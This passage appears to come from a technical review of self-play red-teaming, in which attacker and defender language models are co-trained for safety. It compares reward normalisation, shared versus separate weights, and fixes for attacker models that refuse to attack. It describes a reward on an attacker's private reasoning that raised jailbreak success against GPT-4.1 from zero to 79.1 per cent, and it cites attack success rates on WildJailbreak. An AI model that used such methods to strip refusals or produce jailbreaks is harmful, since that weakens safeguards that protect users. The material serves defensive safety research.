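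Self-RedTeam normalises by role instead, because its attacker and defender share weights. Suppose the defender wins 90 per cent of rounds, with a reward of +1 for each win and −1 for each loss. A pooled batch has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a successful attack gets +1 and a failed one −1. If the attacks are normalised separately, a successful attack gets +3 and a failed one about −0.33. The overall size of the advantages is the same in both cases, but the gap between successful and failed attacks grows from 2 to about 3.3. Pooling would therefore need about 2.8 times as many samples to give the attacker an equally clear signal.

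Liu and colleagues found separate normalisation critical for learning both roles, though their main ablations test other parts of the system. *SPIRAL* (2025), by Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues, offers some support from outside safety. It trains a language model by self-play on simple zero-sum games such as Kuhn poker, where one seat can have a built-in advantage. The method subtracts from each reward the running average for that role in that game. *SPIRAL* reports that without this role-conditioned baseline, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning. The two papers share authors, so they aren't fully independent. Systems with separate models for the attacker and defender avoid the problem automatically, since the attacker's rewards never enter the defender's batch.

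### One set of weights or two

The main reason to share weights is to save memory. Full training with a standard optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a second 7-billion-parameter model adds roughly 112 gigabytes, not counting the memory it uses to process text. Self-RedTeam avoids this extra memory and uses a single copy of the sampling software for both roles.

Small adapters weaken that argument. AdvGRPO trains adapters on top of frozen models, so it can switch the adapter off to get its reference model and doesn't need a separate one. If the attacker and defender start from the same base model, they could each have an adapter and share everything else, as the policies in *Peer Pressure* do. Liu and colleagues favour full training because it seems more robust across model families. Their settings carried over unchanged from Llama to Qwen, while two adapter-based defences were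 more sensitive to the architecture. But those defences work completely differently from co-training, so the comparison is weak evidence about adapters themselves.

Wen and colleagues argue that using one model for both attacker and defender inevitably causes gradient conflicts. If the two roles' gradients have equal length and an angle φ between them, a shared step improves each objective by a factor of 1 + cos φ relative to a step on that objective alone. At 120 degrees each role loses half its progress, and at 180 degrees neither improves. Conflict could therefore stall training, but opposite rewards don't make it inevitable. The attacker's gradient changes which prompts the model writes under attack instructions, and the defender's changes how it answers prompts. A large model may be able to learn both with little interference. Measuring φ during a Self-RedTeam run would settle the question,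 but Wen and colleagues give no such measurement to support their claim.

Comparing finished systems can't settle the question either. In tests by Wen and colleagues, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 44.2 per cent of the time against Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender and 19.8 per cent of the time against MAGIC's. But MAGIC also uses a pre-trained attacker and a different update rule, and the judge used in its training also scored the tests.

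There is better evidence for a more specific problem: attackers sometimes refuse to attack. Self-RedTeam's Llama attacker refused a quarter of its rewriting tasks. Giving the attacker and defender separate weights doesn't prevent this, since an untrained Llama attacker also refuses. But it lets a developer remove the attacker's refusals, as MAGIC and AdvGame do, without changing the defender.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found another fix for attackers that reason before writing. They score the private reasoning from 0 to 10 on commitment to the attack (*m*), conciseness (*n*) and faithfulness to the objective (*φ*), then combine the scores as *m*(*n* + *φ*)/200. A model that abandons the attack in its reasoning therefore scores zero. Their 9-billion-parameter reasoning model succeeded against GPT-4.1 on none of the held-out AdvBench requests before training and on 79.1 per cent afterwards.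 It stopped censoring itself after about ten training steps, so a developer would have good reason not to use this reward on weights that will later serve as the defender.

### Evidence for each choice

| Choice | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged generators with a preference loss | Overreaction to recent updates | Large effect, but from single runs that also averaged the final model |
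| Averaged generators with GRPO | The same | One comparison, in which averaging did serious harm |
| Preference loss instead of GRPO | Erratic rewards and lost usefulness | Weak for safety, with mixed results once the kind of judge matches |
| Ten-step turns instead of one-step turns | Each model chasing a moving opponent | No detectable effect over three seeds |
| Turns instead of simultaneous updates | Outward spirals | Toy games only |
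| A slow defender and a fast attacker | Cycling, and defenders fitted to a weak attacker | Theory only |
| Separate normalisation of each reward | One reward drowning out another | Clear in arithmetic, with a measured gain inside seed noise |
| Separate normalisation of each role | A weak signal for the losing role in a shared model | Clear in arithmetic, reported as critical, with some support from SPIRAL |
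| Separate weights | Conflicting gradients | Argued but not measured |
| Separate weights | Attackers that refuse to attack | Refusals measured, and fixes that spare the defender exist |
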